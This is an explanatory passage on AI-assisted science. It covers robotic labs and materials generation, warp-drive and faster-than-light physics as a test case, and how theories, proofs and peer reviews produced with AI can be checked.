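On the same day, a team at Berkeley reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software identified the products from their X-ray patterns, and the system changed the recipe when an attempt failed. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues reanalysed the patterns and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The most common error was to mistake a disordered crystal for an ordered one. A simulation may predict that two metals alternate regularly through a crystal, when in the real powder they are scattered at random over the same positions. The scattered version was often a compound that chemists already knew, and the two X-ray patterns differ only in some faint peaks. The robots did make compounds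 without much help, but the software could not reliably identify them. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

MatterGen, which Microsoft researchers published in January 2025, comes closer to inverse design because it generates crystals with requested properties. The researchers asked for a bulk modulus, or resistance to squeezing, of 200 gigapascals, and collaborators in Shenzhen made one of the suggested materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Its measured bulk modulus was 169 gigapascals, about 15 percent below the target and close to that of steel. The tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered here too. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later pointed out that the disordered compound had been known since the 1970s and was in MatterGen's training data, so the material was probably not new.

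### Engines and fusion

In June 2024, LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, test-fired a small kerosene rocket engine designed by its Noyron software. The company says the design took less than two weeks. Noyron applies rules and formulas that engineers wrote into it, so its success is stronger evidence of what well-organized engineering knowledge can do than of what language models can do.

In fusion, the best-known result is a controller for an existing machine. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a neural network in a simulator to adjust the 19 magnetic coils that confine a hot plasma. The network then ran the real machine without further training and held the plasma in several requested shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. Each experiment lasts only a couple of seconds, so once the machine is built, a failed attempt wastes little time.

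### Where the method works

Krenn and colleagues name three conditions for designing by computer: a very large number of possible designs, a reliable and fairly fast simulator, and a well-defined score. Antennas and radio chips meet all three, and arithmetic circuits meet them especially well because software can check exactly whether a circuit adds and multiplies correctly. Gravitational wave detectors also meet them, but the computer-generated designs have not been built because testing one would cost so much. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) describes a network that can replace the slow simulator, which speeds up the search but does not make a detector less expensive to build.

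A cheap test can make up for a poor simulator. RFdiffusion, a program from David Baker's laboratory in Seattle, designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, and about one in five of its designs worked in 2023 trials. If that rate holds, a laboratory that orders 20 designs has nearly a 99 percent chance of getting at least one that works. Researchers can't build 20 observatories to test different detector designs, so the simulator they use has to be right about almost everything.

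The method is least useful where nobody can calculate the score. For example, a simulator cannot simply rank candidates for a cable that superconducts at room temperature, because physicists still disagree about what causes superconductivity in cuprates, the family of superconductors Bednorz and Müller discovered. An AI system would have to find a theory good enough to calculate the score, or make and measure samples one after another.

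## Faster-than-light travel as a test case

Suppose somebody asks an AI system for a ship that reaches Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, in five months. Light takes 4.2 years to get there. Nobody knows whether the laws of nature allow such a ship, so the request raises a physics question as well as an engineering one. Physicists have worked on that question in detail since 1994. They have published solutions, refuted some and proved theorems about others, and their work gives a fair idea of what an AI could return.

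### Messages that arrive before they leave

Special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, rules out accelerating a ship to the speed of light, because the energy required grows without limit as its speed approaches that of light. Even a signal that travelled faster than light from the start would, for some observers, arrive before it was sent.

Two observers in relative motion disagree about how much time passes between two events. If a signal travels at speed *u* and takes a time Δ*t* to arrive, an observer moving in the same direction at speed *v* measures

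$$\Delta t' = \Delta t\,\frac{1 - uv/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

If *u* is no greater than the speed of light, *c*, the top of the fraction is positive, and all observers agree that the signal left before it arrived. If *u* is greater than *c*, the top is negative for any observer moving faster than *c*²/*u*. For a signal at ten times the speed of light, that threshold is a tenth of the speed of light. An observer at half the speed of light gets 1 − 5 = −4 on top and 0.87 below, so the travel time is multiplied by −4.6. For this observer, a message that takes one year by the Earth's clocks arrives 4.6 years before it is sent.

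This becomes a paradox if the observer can reply the same way. Suppose she is on a ship leaving the Earth at half the speed of light, and the message reaches her after one year, when she is ten light years away. She replies at ten times the speed of light relative to her ship. Her reply reaches the Earth 3.2 years before the original message was sent, so people there could read it and decide not to send the message.

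The argument assumes that her transmitter works as well for her as the Earth's does for people on Earth, because in relativity the same laws of physics hold for all steadily moving observers. Anyone who proposes faster-than-light travel therefore has to give up that equality, accept that effects can come before their causes, or explain what would prevent the second trip.

### A bubble that carries the ship

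General relativity is slightly more permissive, because its speed limit is local. Nothing can overtake a ray of light beside it, but space itself can stretch, and distant galaxies can move apart faster than light without either of them outrunning light nearby. Alcubierre (1994), in *The warp drive*, used this to describe a ship that moves because the space around it changes shape. In units where the speed of light is 1, his spacetime has the metric

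$$ds^2 = -dt^2 + \left(dx - v_s f(r_s)\,dt\right)^2 + dy^2 + dz^2$$

A metric is a rule for calculating the separation between nearby events. Here *v_s* is the ship's speed and *r_s* is the distance from the ship. The function *f* is 1 near the ship and falls to 0 farther out, so the spacetime is ordinary far away.

Light follows paths where *ds* is zero, so along the direction of travel it moves at *v_s f* ± 1. Far from the ship, this is the usual speed of light in either direction. Inside the bubble, if the ship moves at ten times the speed of light, light aimed forwards moves at 11 times the speed of light, and light aimed backwards is still carried forwards at 9 times. The ship therefore never outruns the light around it. Its clock runs at the same rate as clocks on Earth, and the crew feel no acceleration.

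The changes happen in the wall of the bubble, where *f* falls from 1 to 0. Alcubierre calculated that small volumes of space there shrink in front of the ship and grow behind it, fastest where *f* falls most steeply. By his formula, a bubble that accelerated at 100 times the Earth's gravity for half the journey and slowed down at the same rate for the other half would reach Proxima Centauri in about five months, with a top speed of nearly 21 times that of light.

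So an AI could answer the request immediately by copying this metric. The catch is that Alcubierre worked backwards. Physicists usually start with some matter and use Einstein's equations to find how it curves spacetime. Alcubierre chose the curvature first and used the equations to find out what matter it would take. This works for any smooth geometry, so it says nothing about whether the matter exists. For the warp drive, the energy density is

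$$-\frac{1}{8\pi}\,\frac{v_s^2\,(y^2+z^2)}{4r_s^2}\left(\frac{df}{dr_s}\right)^2$$

Everything after the minus sign is a square, so the energy density is never positive, whatever shape *f* has and however slowly the ship goes. The negative energy is mostly in a ring around the ship's middle.

Negative energy means an energy density below that of empty space. Ordinary matter obeys the weak energy condition, under which no observer measures a negative energy density. Quantum theory allows small exceptions. In the Casimir effect, two metal plates very close together exclude some of the fluctuations of empty space, so the energy density between them falls below zero. For plates a thousandth of a millimetre apart, the deficit is equivalent to the mass of about three hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre.

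### How much negative energy

Quantum theory also limits the exceptions, because the more negative the energy is, the less time it can last. In 1997 Pfenning and Ford, in *The unphysical nature of "Warp Drive"*, applied one such limit to Alcubierre's bubble. Doubling the thickness of the bubble's wall cuts the negative energy density it requires to a quarter, but an observer then spends twice as long in the wall, which cuts the density that quantum theory allows to a sixteenth. They found that the wall can therefore be no thicker than about a hundred Planck lengths (some 10⁻³³ metres) multiplied by the ship's speed as a multiple of the speed of light.

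A thin wall needs more negative energy because *f* has to fall more steeply. For a bubble 100 metres in radius moving at the speed of light, Pfenning and Ford calculated a total of −6.2 × 10⁶² kilograms, which is negative and about ten orders of magnitude larger than the mass of the visible universe. If somebody could get around the quantum limit and build a wall one metre thick, the total would fall to about a quarter of the Sun's mass. Even then, the wall would on average be more than ten million times as dense as an atomic nucleus and about 10⁴⁵ times as dense as the region between the Casimir plates.

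*A 'warp drive' with more reasonable total energy requirements* (Van Den Broeck, 1999) describes a way to reduce the negative energy a warp bubble needs. Because that energy depends on the bubble's outer surface, the design shrinks the outside to about the size of an atomic nucleus, 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres in radius, and stretches the space inside into a pocket 200 metres across. This reduces the negative energy to roughly the mass of the Sun, plus a few solar masses of positive energy. The design satisfies the same quantum limit, but its densities reach nearly 10⁹⁴ kilograms per cubic metre and space curves sharply over about ten Planck lengths. Nobody has tested general relativity anywhere near that scale, so the design may rely on the theory where it no longer holds.

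These are the kinds of quantities that computers are good at optimizing. *Unexplored Opportunities for Automatic Differentiation in Astrophysics* (2025) proposes representing the bubble's shape with a neural network and letting a program adjust it to better satisfy the physical constraints. For Alcubierre's own metric, it is possible to work out in advance how much this could achieve. Pfenning and Ford's formula for the total, in units where the speed of light and the gravitational constant are both 1, is

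$$E = -\frac{v_s^2}{12}\int_0^\infty r^2\left(\frac{df}{dr}\right)^2 dr$$

The energy is not positive for any shape of bubble. For a bubble with a flat interior 100 metres in radius, the least energy is needed when *f* falls in inverse proportion to the distance from the centre. This shape needs about a hundredth of the energy of the one-metre wall, equivalent to a few times the mass of Jupiter. But its wall spreads over hundreds of metres, and the quantum limit rules out walls even a billionth of a billionth as thick.

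The 2025 proposal also gives a formula for the energy density that differs from Alcubierre's. Its first term is never negative, and it assumes that the bubble is not moving. A program that minimized negative energy using this formula could report a success that Einstein's equations do not support, much as Thompson's circuit scored well by exploiting quirks of one chip.

### Whether ordinary matter could do it

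In *Superluminal travel requires negative energies*, Olum (1998) proved that, under fairly general conditions, no geometry allows faster-than-light travel without negative energy. Even a better reasoner could not find such a geometry under those conditions. Olum defines faster-than-light travel as a path that reaches its destination before any neighbouring path does.

If parallel rays of light leave a small flat patch near the Earth and the middle one takes a faster path, it arrives before its neighbours. The front of the light then bulges forwards in the middle, so the rays spread apart. Ordinary matter bends parallel rays towards each other, as a magnifying glass does. In general relativity, only negative energy can make them spread apart in this way, so there must be some along the path.

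Olum's theorem assumes general relativity and a path that encounters some matter or tidal force. It does not rule out faster-than-light travel because, as he points out, quantum fields can violate the weak energy condition. Light crossing between two Casimir plates fits his definition of faster-than-light travel, although his calculation leaves out the mass of the plates and of whatever holds them apart.

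In 2020 the physicist Erik Lentz seemed to have found a way round the problem. *Breaking the Warp Barrier* (Lentz, 2020) described a faster-than-light bubble with only positive energy, which he said an electrically conducting plasma could supply. A bubble with a radius of 100 metres and a wall one metre thick would need energy equivalent to a few tenths of the Sun's mass, times its speed in units of the speed of light. That is still far beyond what engineers could provide, but the bubble would at least use a familiar material. The popular press covered the paper widely.

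Santiago, Schuster and Visser (2021), in *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition*, objected that Lentz had calculated the energy density only for observers carried along by the moving space, while the weak energy condition covers every observer. Energy density depends on how the observer moves. For example, if a material at rest has an energy density of 1 unit and a tension of 2 units, far more than any real cable could bear, an observer moving along the line of tension at 0.8 times the speed of light measures an energy density of −0.78 units. Santiago and colleagues also pointed out that Lentz had matched his plasma only to Einstein's equations for the energy density, its flow and the overall pressure. These are five of the ten equations, so he had not found a solution.

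They proved that all drives of a broad type, which includes Alcubierre's and Lentz's, need negative energy. The simplest part of the proof concerns bubbles like Lentz's, in which the flow of space doesn't rotate. Observers carried along with the flow measure an energy density that adds up to exactly zero over all space, provided the flow dies away quickly enough with distance, so if the density is positive anywhere, it must be negative somewhere else.

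Lentz's published plots, however, showed positive energy everywhere. Celmaster and Rubin (2025) resolved the conflict in *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* by rebuilding his geometry and recalculating the energy. They found negative regions even for the observers Lentz had chosen, and traced the difference partly to a wrong sign. The function at the centre of his paper did not solve his own equation. They corrected it and also tried a different arrangement of sources, but both versions still had negative energy. As they refined the grid, the total energy approached zero, as the theorem predicts.

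Nobody published this recalculation for five years. An AI agent could probably have done it much sooner, since it involves only known equations and careful bookkeeping. GPT-6 Astra had already found mistakes of this sort in physicists' solutions to TheoPhysEval problems.

The best positive result is for a warp drive that travels slower than light. *Analyzing Warp Drive Spacetimes with Warp Factory* (2024), which used a program that calculates the matter a given geometry needs, had concluded that the proposals so far were unphysical. Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues from the same group then took a shell of ordinary matter and added a small amount of Alcubierre's flowing space inside it, in *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution* (2024). By their calculation, the result satisfies all the usual energy conditions. It moves at a constant speed, and they did not model how it would reach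 that speed. *Introducing Physical Warp Drives* (2021) had argued that any warp drive is a shell of material that coasts and therefore needs some other form of propulsion. A slower-than-light shell would do little that an ordinary spacecraft can't.

Fuchs and colleagues tested the energy conditions at each point for a sample of observers moving in 100 directions at ten speeds. A sample can miss an observer who measures a negative value. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026) addresses that problem. *Novel Realizations of Warp Drive Spacetimes as Solutions of General Relativity* (2026) looks for warp fields that respect the full structure of Einstein's equations, instead of choosing a geometry and accepting whatever matter it implies, but does not address the energy conditions.

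### Steering, wormholes and time loops

Even with unlimited negative energy, a crew would have trouble using Alcubierre's bubble. *Warp drive basics* (2021), by Alcubierre and the physicist Francisco Lobo, explains that the crew cannot create or control the bubble. Once the bubble moves faster than light, no signal from the ship can reach its front edge, so someone else would have to lay out the route beforehand.

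Everett and Roman (1997), in *A Superluminal Subway*, studied physicist Sergei Krasnikov's proposed way around this. A ship travels out at just under the speed of light and alters the space behind it, leaving a tube through which it can return much faster. The crew could be home soon after they left, as measured on Earth. Everett and Roman found that even a modest tube would need unphysically large amounts of negative energy.

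Wormholes, tunnels joining distant places, have the same difficulty. Light rays come together as they enter a wormhole and spread apart as they leave, so something must push them apart. Pfenning and Ford report that, under the quantum limits, a static wormhole would have to be either a few Planck lengths across or lined with an extremely thin band of negative energy. Lobo's 2007 review, *Exotic solutions in General Relativity*, treats wormholes and warp drives together for this reason.

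A single Alcubierre bubble does not create a time loop, though Alcubierre guessed that a similar geometry could. Allen Everett showed in 1996 how to make one with two bubbles, one for each leg of a journey like the message and reply above. Everett and Roman found that two Krasnikov tubes would also make a time machine.

In these early versions, the traveller needed a rocket to change her speed between the two trips. Shoshany and Snodgrass (2023), in *Warp Drives and Closed Timelike Curves*, removed the rocket by letting clocks run at different rates in different parts of the bubble, so the bubble sets her down already moving at the right speed for the second trip. They wrote down a complete spacetime in which a freely falling traveller meets her own past. It still needs negative energy, but they suspect that this comes from the type of geometry they used, not from faster-than-light travel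 in general. Olum's theorem makes that hard to accept, unless the travel falls outside his definition.

Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics prevent time machines, but nobody has proved it. If he was right, any design that two travellers could use to create a time loop will not work, even if nobody has found the flaw yet.

### Wolfram's engineering problem

Some physicists think the possibility of faster-than-light travel depends on what space is made of. In *Faster than Light in Our Model of Physics*, Stephen Wolfram considers the question using his own model, where space is a network of perhaps 10⁴⁰⁰ abstract points and time is the step-by-step updating of the network by a simple rule. He argues that relativity emerges from this network on large scales, as the smooth flow of water emerges from molecules.

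Wolfram increasingly suspects that faster-than-light travel is possible in principle and is "just" an engineering problem. He compares it to a molecule crossing a room full of air. The molecule moves at about 500 metres a second but keeps colliding with others, so it would take days to drift five metres. If it could predict where every other molecule would be, it could dodge them all and cross in a hundredth of a second. Something that could predict the fine structure of space might similarly travel through it faster than light. Another possible route is a chance connection in the network between two points that are otherwise far apart.

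The difficulty is calculating what the network will do. Wolfram thinks that its behaviour is computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find out is to work through every step. If so, the engineering problem might be unsolvable even with all the computing resources in the universe. A more intelligent AI would not necessarily get any further, because intelligence helps by finding shortcuts and here there would be none.

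Wolfram also denies that his tunnels would allow time travel. Every update in the network depends only on earlier ones, and under his assumptions the chain of dependence never loops back, so a tunnel could connect distant places without letting an effect come before its cause. This avoids the paradox, but it seems to require one true order of events underneath the many that relativity treats as equally valid. No one has yet confirmed a novel prediction from his model, so for now it is a reason to keep the question open but not evidence that the ship could work.

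### What an AI could send back

An AI system asked for the five-month ship could return a proof that it is impossible under stated assumptions, a design that needs matter nobody has seen, or a new theory in which the ship works. Its answer could also be wrong. Published papers contain several kinds of mistakes, and checking the answer for these would be a sensible start.

The simplest mistake is to propose a geometry that only appears to allow faster-than-light travel. Olum gives an example in which a star appears to stay fixed one light year away, but a ray of light reaches it in 0.62 years. A change of coordinates shows that the spacetime is flat and that the star has been moving towards the Earth, and is 0.62 light years away when the light arrives. Santiago and colleagues found that a series of warp drives published in physics journals were also just flat spacetime.

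A proof that faster-than-light travel is impossible would be the easiest answer to check, at least in part, because Lean could confirm every step, leaving physicists to examine the assumptions. Olum's theorem is a proof of this kind, but it assumes the weak energy condition, which quantum fields violate. A stronger theorem would assume only something that quantum fields are known to obey. One candidate is that positive energy must outweigh any negative energy over the whole of an observer's path. Pfenning and Ford's limit implies this for simple fields in flat spacetime. The AI would have to show that this condition, or a similar one, also holds where spacetime is strongly curved. Even then, the proof would apply only where general relativity and quantum field theory hold.

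AI could most readily produce a design that calls for exotic matter, since Alcubierre's method yields one for any geometry. Verifying the design would mean checking that it satisfies all ten of Einstein's equations, that the energy figures hold for every observer and not just a sample, and that the bubble can form from ordinary space, stay stable and stop. Good numerical tools exist for the earlier checks. Validating the design would require the exotic matter itself, and until someone produced it, the design would establish only what the ship needs. A first experiment might weigh the energy between Casimir plates to test whether negative energy has the gravity that Einstein's equations give it, as a warp drive requires. Someone would then need to produce negative energy in much larger amounts, which the known quantum limits suggest they couldn't do.

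A new theory would be the most exciting answer and the hardest to support. It would have to agree with relativity wherever experimenters have tested it, and predict what happens on the traveller's return trip in the example above. A theory could avoid the paradox by having one preferred state of motion, with all faster-than-light speeds measured relative to it. Experimenters could then look for small differences between results from laboratories moving in different directions. So far such experiments have found none, which limits how large the effect can be but doesn't rule it out. Even a confirmed effect might not lead to a ship, since Carroll's argument implies that new laws would barely affect the matter people can build with.

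Santiago and colleagues list the remaining ways to avoid the theorem: change the theory of gravity, the definition of a warp drive or the energy conditions, rely on large-scale quantum effects, or accept singularities or time travel. They find none of these appealing. The list is useful for judging an AI's answer, because a claimed solution that uses none of these options conflicts with the theorem.

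### The value of a well-supported "no"

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the two temperatures a heat engine works between set a limit on its efficiency. An engine that takes in heat at 600 °C and gives it off at 30 °C can turn at most 65 percent of the heat into work. The limit ended many hopes, but engineers could also use it to see how much room for improvement they had left and that hotter steam would give them more.

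A good proof that faster-than-light travel is impossible could be useful in the same way. It would show experimenters which assumptions were worth testing and keep designers from working on warp bubbles that cannot exist. It would also let an AI system turn to the goal behind the person's request. If the goal is to send a message to Proxima Centauri and get a reply within a year, the proof would show that this is impossible, because light needs almost eight and a half years for the round trip.

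Known physics already allows a crew to reach distant stars while they are still young. A ship that accelerated at the strength of Earth's gravity for half the journey and braked at the same rate for the other half would reach Proxima Centauri in about 5.9 years by Earth's clocks and 3.5 years by its own. A star a thousand light years away would take the crew about 13 years, though more than a thousand would pass on Earth. Designing such a ship would be an engineering problem, and an extremely difficult one. Accelerating a thousand-tonne ship to its top speed on the way to Proxima Centauri would take about 300 years of the world's present energy use, not counting the fuel it would have to carry or the energy needed to stop.

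## How a proposed theory can be checked

If an AI system answered a request for a faster-than-light ship with a new theory of space and time, physicists would first look for contradictions inside the theory, which may take an afternoon. They would then compare it with theories and measurements they already trust, and search the literature in case somebody had already proposed or refuted it. If the theory passed these checks, it might deserve an experiment, which could take years and cost far more.

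### Contradictions, and what Lean can find

Units are the quickest thing to check. Einstein's formula for Mercury's perihelion gives an angle, so its units must cancel. They do, because *a* and *T* times *c* are both lengths. If the result had been in metres, the formula would have been wrong even if the derivation looked good. Physicists also check that probabilities add up to one and that results do not depend on how anyone labels points in space.

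A formal proof is the most thorough check of this sort. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) illustrates its scope with a small example. The paper defines a particle in Lean as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, and defines the particle's kinetic energy as ½*mv*². Lean then confirms that this energy is never negative.

If the author had typed a third instead of a half, Lean would still accept the proof, because a third of *mv*² is never negative either. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions are what the author meant. The author could catch this slip by trying to prove another known fact, for example that a two-kilogram particle moving at one metre a second has one joule of kinetic energy. Many physics projects require proofs of this kind before they accept a definition.

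Even a definition that is coded as intended may not fit nature. At 90 percent of the speed of light, for example, the formula ½*mv*² gives less than a third of a particle's true kinetic energy. A theorem based on that formula would still be true of the particle defined in the code, and only measurements can show that real particles behave differently.

A theory can have two other faults even when its proofs are valid. If its assumptions contradict one another, any statement can be proved from them, so a proposal should also include a proof that something satisfies all the assumptions at once. An unnamed critic complained that Chandrasekaran's preprint on quantum gravity lacked such a proof. Krippendorf and colleagues also warn about theorems with impressive names that only restate a definition. For example, somebody can "prove" that energy is conserved by including conservation in the definition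 of the system.

Formal proof has already brought to light a mistake that physicists had missed for twenty years. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add a widely cited 2006 paper to a library of formalized physics. The 2006 paper studies a popular extension of the Standard Model with two Higgs fields instead of one, and gives a condition for the energy of the fields to have a lowest possible value. Without a lowest value, the fields could release energy forever. Tooby-Smith chose the paper because he expected it to be easy and correct, but he found an example that meets the condition and has no lowest energy, and he verified it in Lean.

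The condition fails in borderline cases, which are easy to overlook. In an endless row of wells, each a metre deeper than the last, every well has a bottom, but there is no lowest point. The energy of two Higgs fields can likewise have a lower limit in each direction but no lower limit overall. Tooby-Smith's corrected condition requires a single lower limit for all directions. He expects the error to have little effect on later work, partly because many authors use only the part of the energy that the error does not affect. He did the work without extensive help from AI. Because this was one of the first physics papers that anyone had tried to formalize, he suspects there are many more such errors, though one case is too few to estimate how many.

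Formalized physics is still a small field. Mathlib, the shared Lean library for mathematics, held 289,120 theorems in September 2026. Its counterpart Physlib covers basic topics such as electromagnetism and parts of quantum field theory, string theory and quantum information, but it has no paid reviewers. Michael Douglas and colleagues used Claude to help formalize the quantum theory of a field whose particles never interact, about the simplest quantum field theory there is. Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI systems are now very good at proving theorems that somebody has already stated but less reliable at choosing definitions. They also point out that a formal proof can be too long to read. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is 13 million lines long.

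### Agreement with what people already know

A new theory has to give the old answers wherever experiments have confirmed them. Special relativity, for instance, replaces ½*mv*² with

$$E = mc^2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}-1\right) = \tfrac12 mv^2\left(1 + \tfrac34\frac{v^2}{c^2} + \dots\right)$$

For an airliner, relativity's first correction to the kinetic energy formula ½*mv*² is about half a part in a trillion, so nobody working with airliners could have noticed that the old formula was wrong. If the relativistic formula had given twice ½*mv*² at low speeds, physicists could have discarded it at once.

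Agreement with existing data is weak evidence for a new theory, because theorists usually build a theory to fit that data. The comparison can also go wrong in ways that are hard to see. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) warns that an AI agent analysing particle data may reach a result that looks statistically sound through faulty physics or a bug in its code. One safeguard is to finalise the analysis on simulated events before applying it to the real data, so that nobody can adjust it to get the result they want.

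### An old question and a test of something else

A literature search is difficult because an earlier answer may use different mathematics. The best-known failure involving AI is Steve Hsu's article, whose main idea came from GPT-5.

In ordinary quantum mechanics, the rule for how a system changes over time does not depend on the system's state. In 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed nonlinear theories, in which it does. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that these theories would allow signals faster than light. Suppose that Alice and Bob each hold one of two entangled particles whose spins always turn out to be opposite, and that the rule for Bob's particle has an extra term proportional to its average spin. Before anyone measures, the average is zero and the extra term does nothing. When Alice measures her particle and finds its spin pointing up, Bob's must point down, so the extra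 term takes effect at once, however far away he is.

Another approach came from GPT-5. Relativity has no single "now", so a physicist can slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and a theory's predictions must not depend on the choice. To test this, the physicist moves a slice forward slightly at one place and then at another far away, and repeats the two steps in the opposite order. The results should match. *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) works out what this requires of a nonlinear theory.

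Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the condition instead tests whether the rule at each place uses only information from that place. An ordinary linear theory with instant influences between distant places fails it, while Weinberg's original theory passes, although it would let Alice signal to Bob. Hsu had noticed that Weinberg's theory passes if operations at distant places don't interfere with one another, but argued that nonlinear evolution would not preserve this independence. Oppenheim considers that argument unwarranted, and Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, argues that the independence does survive. Diósi concludes that the theory's equation is compatible with relativity and that problems arise only when someone makes a measurement, whereas Oppenheim counts the theory as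 violating relativity.

Hsu replied in the comments on Oppenheim's blog post that the question deserved another look because physicists still propose nonlinear theories. One, by Kaplan and Rajendran, was meant to avoid the 1990 objection but fails the new condition, so the condition may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. Kajuri thinks this could be the paper's most important result, but pointed out that a 1994 theorem undermines the equation it starts from. Hsu replied that the theorem concerns evolution between distant slices, while his condition concerns tiny steps. Oppenheim maintains that the 1990 objection already covers Kaplan and Rajendran's theory. Hsu's replies therefore defend at most a way to rule out some nonlinear theories, which is less than the paper claims.

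By then the paper had passed several checks. *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* describes how Hsu used some copies of the models to generate each step and others to look for errors. He also checked the paper himself, and the referees of *Physics Letters B* accepted it. Oppenheim later asked three leading models to review it, and none noticed that the test was the wrong one until he prompted them. A formal proof of the central condition would not have exposed the error either, since Oppenheim did not dispute the mathematics used to derive that condition. Today's models are much better at finding mistakes. GPT-6 Astra corrected physicists' own answers in TheoPhysEval, but those mistakes were mostly slips in calculations whose purpose was clear.

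### How many wrong theories pass

People used to propose theories slowly enough that a single successful prediction was impressive. AI systems could propose so many that some wrong ones would pass several tests by luck. Suppose they produce a million theories, all wrong, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing any given test. On average, about 50,000 would pass the first test, 2,500 the first two, 125 the first three, six the first four, and 0.3 all five. There would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one wrong theory passed all five.

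Bayes' rule shows the same problem for a single theory. Suppose physicists give it one chance in a thousand of being right, and a right theory always passes. After one success, its probability is

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.05\times 0.999} \approx 0.02$$

If one in a thousand proposed theories is right, and a wrong theory has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, then testing all thousand will pass the right theory and about fifty wrong ones. A theory that passes therefore has about a 2 percent chance of being right. Passing a second independent test raises that chance to about 29 percent, and passing a third raises it to 89 percent. Particle physicists claim a discovery only when chance alone would produce so strong a signal about once in 3.5 million tries, which is close to the odds of a wrong theory passing five of the 5 percent tests in a row.

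The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Two measurements with the same faulty telescope count as one test, and theories that share an assumption tend to pass or fail together. The number of candidates the developers tried also matters. A theory chosen as the best of a million may look identical in print to one proposed on its own, so developers should publish how many they tried.

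If checks that take little effort remove 95 percent of the wrong theories, they shorten the list of candidates as much as an experiment would.

### Theories that no measurement can separate

Some rival theories make the same predictions about everything measurable, a situation philosophers call underdetermination. Einstein described gravity as the curvature of spacetime, while teleparallel gravity describes it as a kind of twisting. In its standard form, teleparallel gravity has equations equivalent to Einstein's, so both theories predict the same bending of starlight and the same extra shift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century. If an AI system proposed the twisting version, no experiment could show that it was better or worse than Einstein's.

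The choice between equivalent theories can still matter. Richard Feynman argued in his 1965 Nobel lecture that such theories suggest different ideas to a physicist trying to go beyond them. Krippendorf and colleagues add that one formulation may make a calculation much easier than another, and that proving them equivalent lets people carry results from one to the other. An AI system could help with these proofs, because whether two sets of equations are equivalent is a well-defined problem.

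More often, competing theories make different predictions, but only about things nobody can yet measure, such as the small correction to a black hole's entropy. Later measurements may still decide between them. Whitehead's rival to general relativity agreed with the eclipse measurements, but later ones ruled it out. If an AI system worked out where two theories' predictions differ most, and by how much, experimenters would know what to build.

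### The shortage of people who can check

For now, physicists do most of the checking, and they already have too much to check. Most of the time spent on OpenAI's graviton formula went to checking it and writing it up, and people needed weeks to check the paper that ChatGPT and Claude drafted in hours. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had Claude do a research project, found that he needed his own expertise to judge whether its work was accurate, which limits who can do the checking.

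The number of papers keeps growing. Counted by original submission date, high-energy theory papers rose about 13 percent in January, from 544 to 617, and about 30 percent over January to October, so the rise must have been much faster later in the year. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, at first thought that submissions had nearly doubled in the winter of 2025–26, but a reader pointed out that the search had counted papers by the date of their latest revision. Another physicist commented that he had noticed a shortage of interesting papers, and that his local journal club struggled to find any worth discussing. Schwartz told Understanding AI that many of the new papers are badly written but that the science is probably solid. Aron Wall of Syracuse University mostly reads papers that somebody has recommended to him.

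*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author writes an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to repeat the work of checking. If thirty physicists each spend two days on a preprint that took a day to generate, they spend sixty days checking one day's work. One way to reduce this repetition is to record who has already checked the preprint. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) proposes a scale for AI-assisted proofs that runs from no complete check, through a check by the authors and one by an independent expert, to formal verification. It advises against publishing a theorem without at least a complete check by the authors, except in unusual circumstances.

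Liu (2026) describes a loop in which too many submissions overload referees and make their reviews less accurate. Weak papers then have a better chance of acceptance, which encourages people to submit more of them.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers could help break this loop because they are cheap and don't get tired. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best single system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, ran a similar test with 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers, a subject much closer to theoretical physics. Their own system, Skepthical, found 71 percent. Small models did far worse in that test, and in *ProReviewer* (2026) the best reviewer, a small model trained for the job, found only 27 percent of planted errors. All these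 tests used models older than GPT-6 Astra, so the best systems would probably score higher now.

Skepthical did better partly because it had to open the cited papers. It caught 47 percent of misrepresented citations in the astrophysics papers, and no other system caught more than 27 percent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have fetched the same papers but never did. This suggests that a reviewer should be required to search the literature, not just given access to it. Requiring a search might also help with old questions like Hsu's.

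Asking several AI systems to look for errors is better than asking one, but it helps less than it appears to. In Litvak's test, eleven systems together found 93 of 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have found them all. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. A physics paper can likewise leave out the condition under which its result holds. Shared blind spots are a particular worry if AI models both write and referee papers. An anonymous commenter on Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* said that a journal from a large publisher had already sent him AI-generated referee reports.

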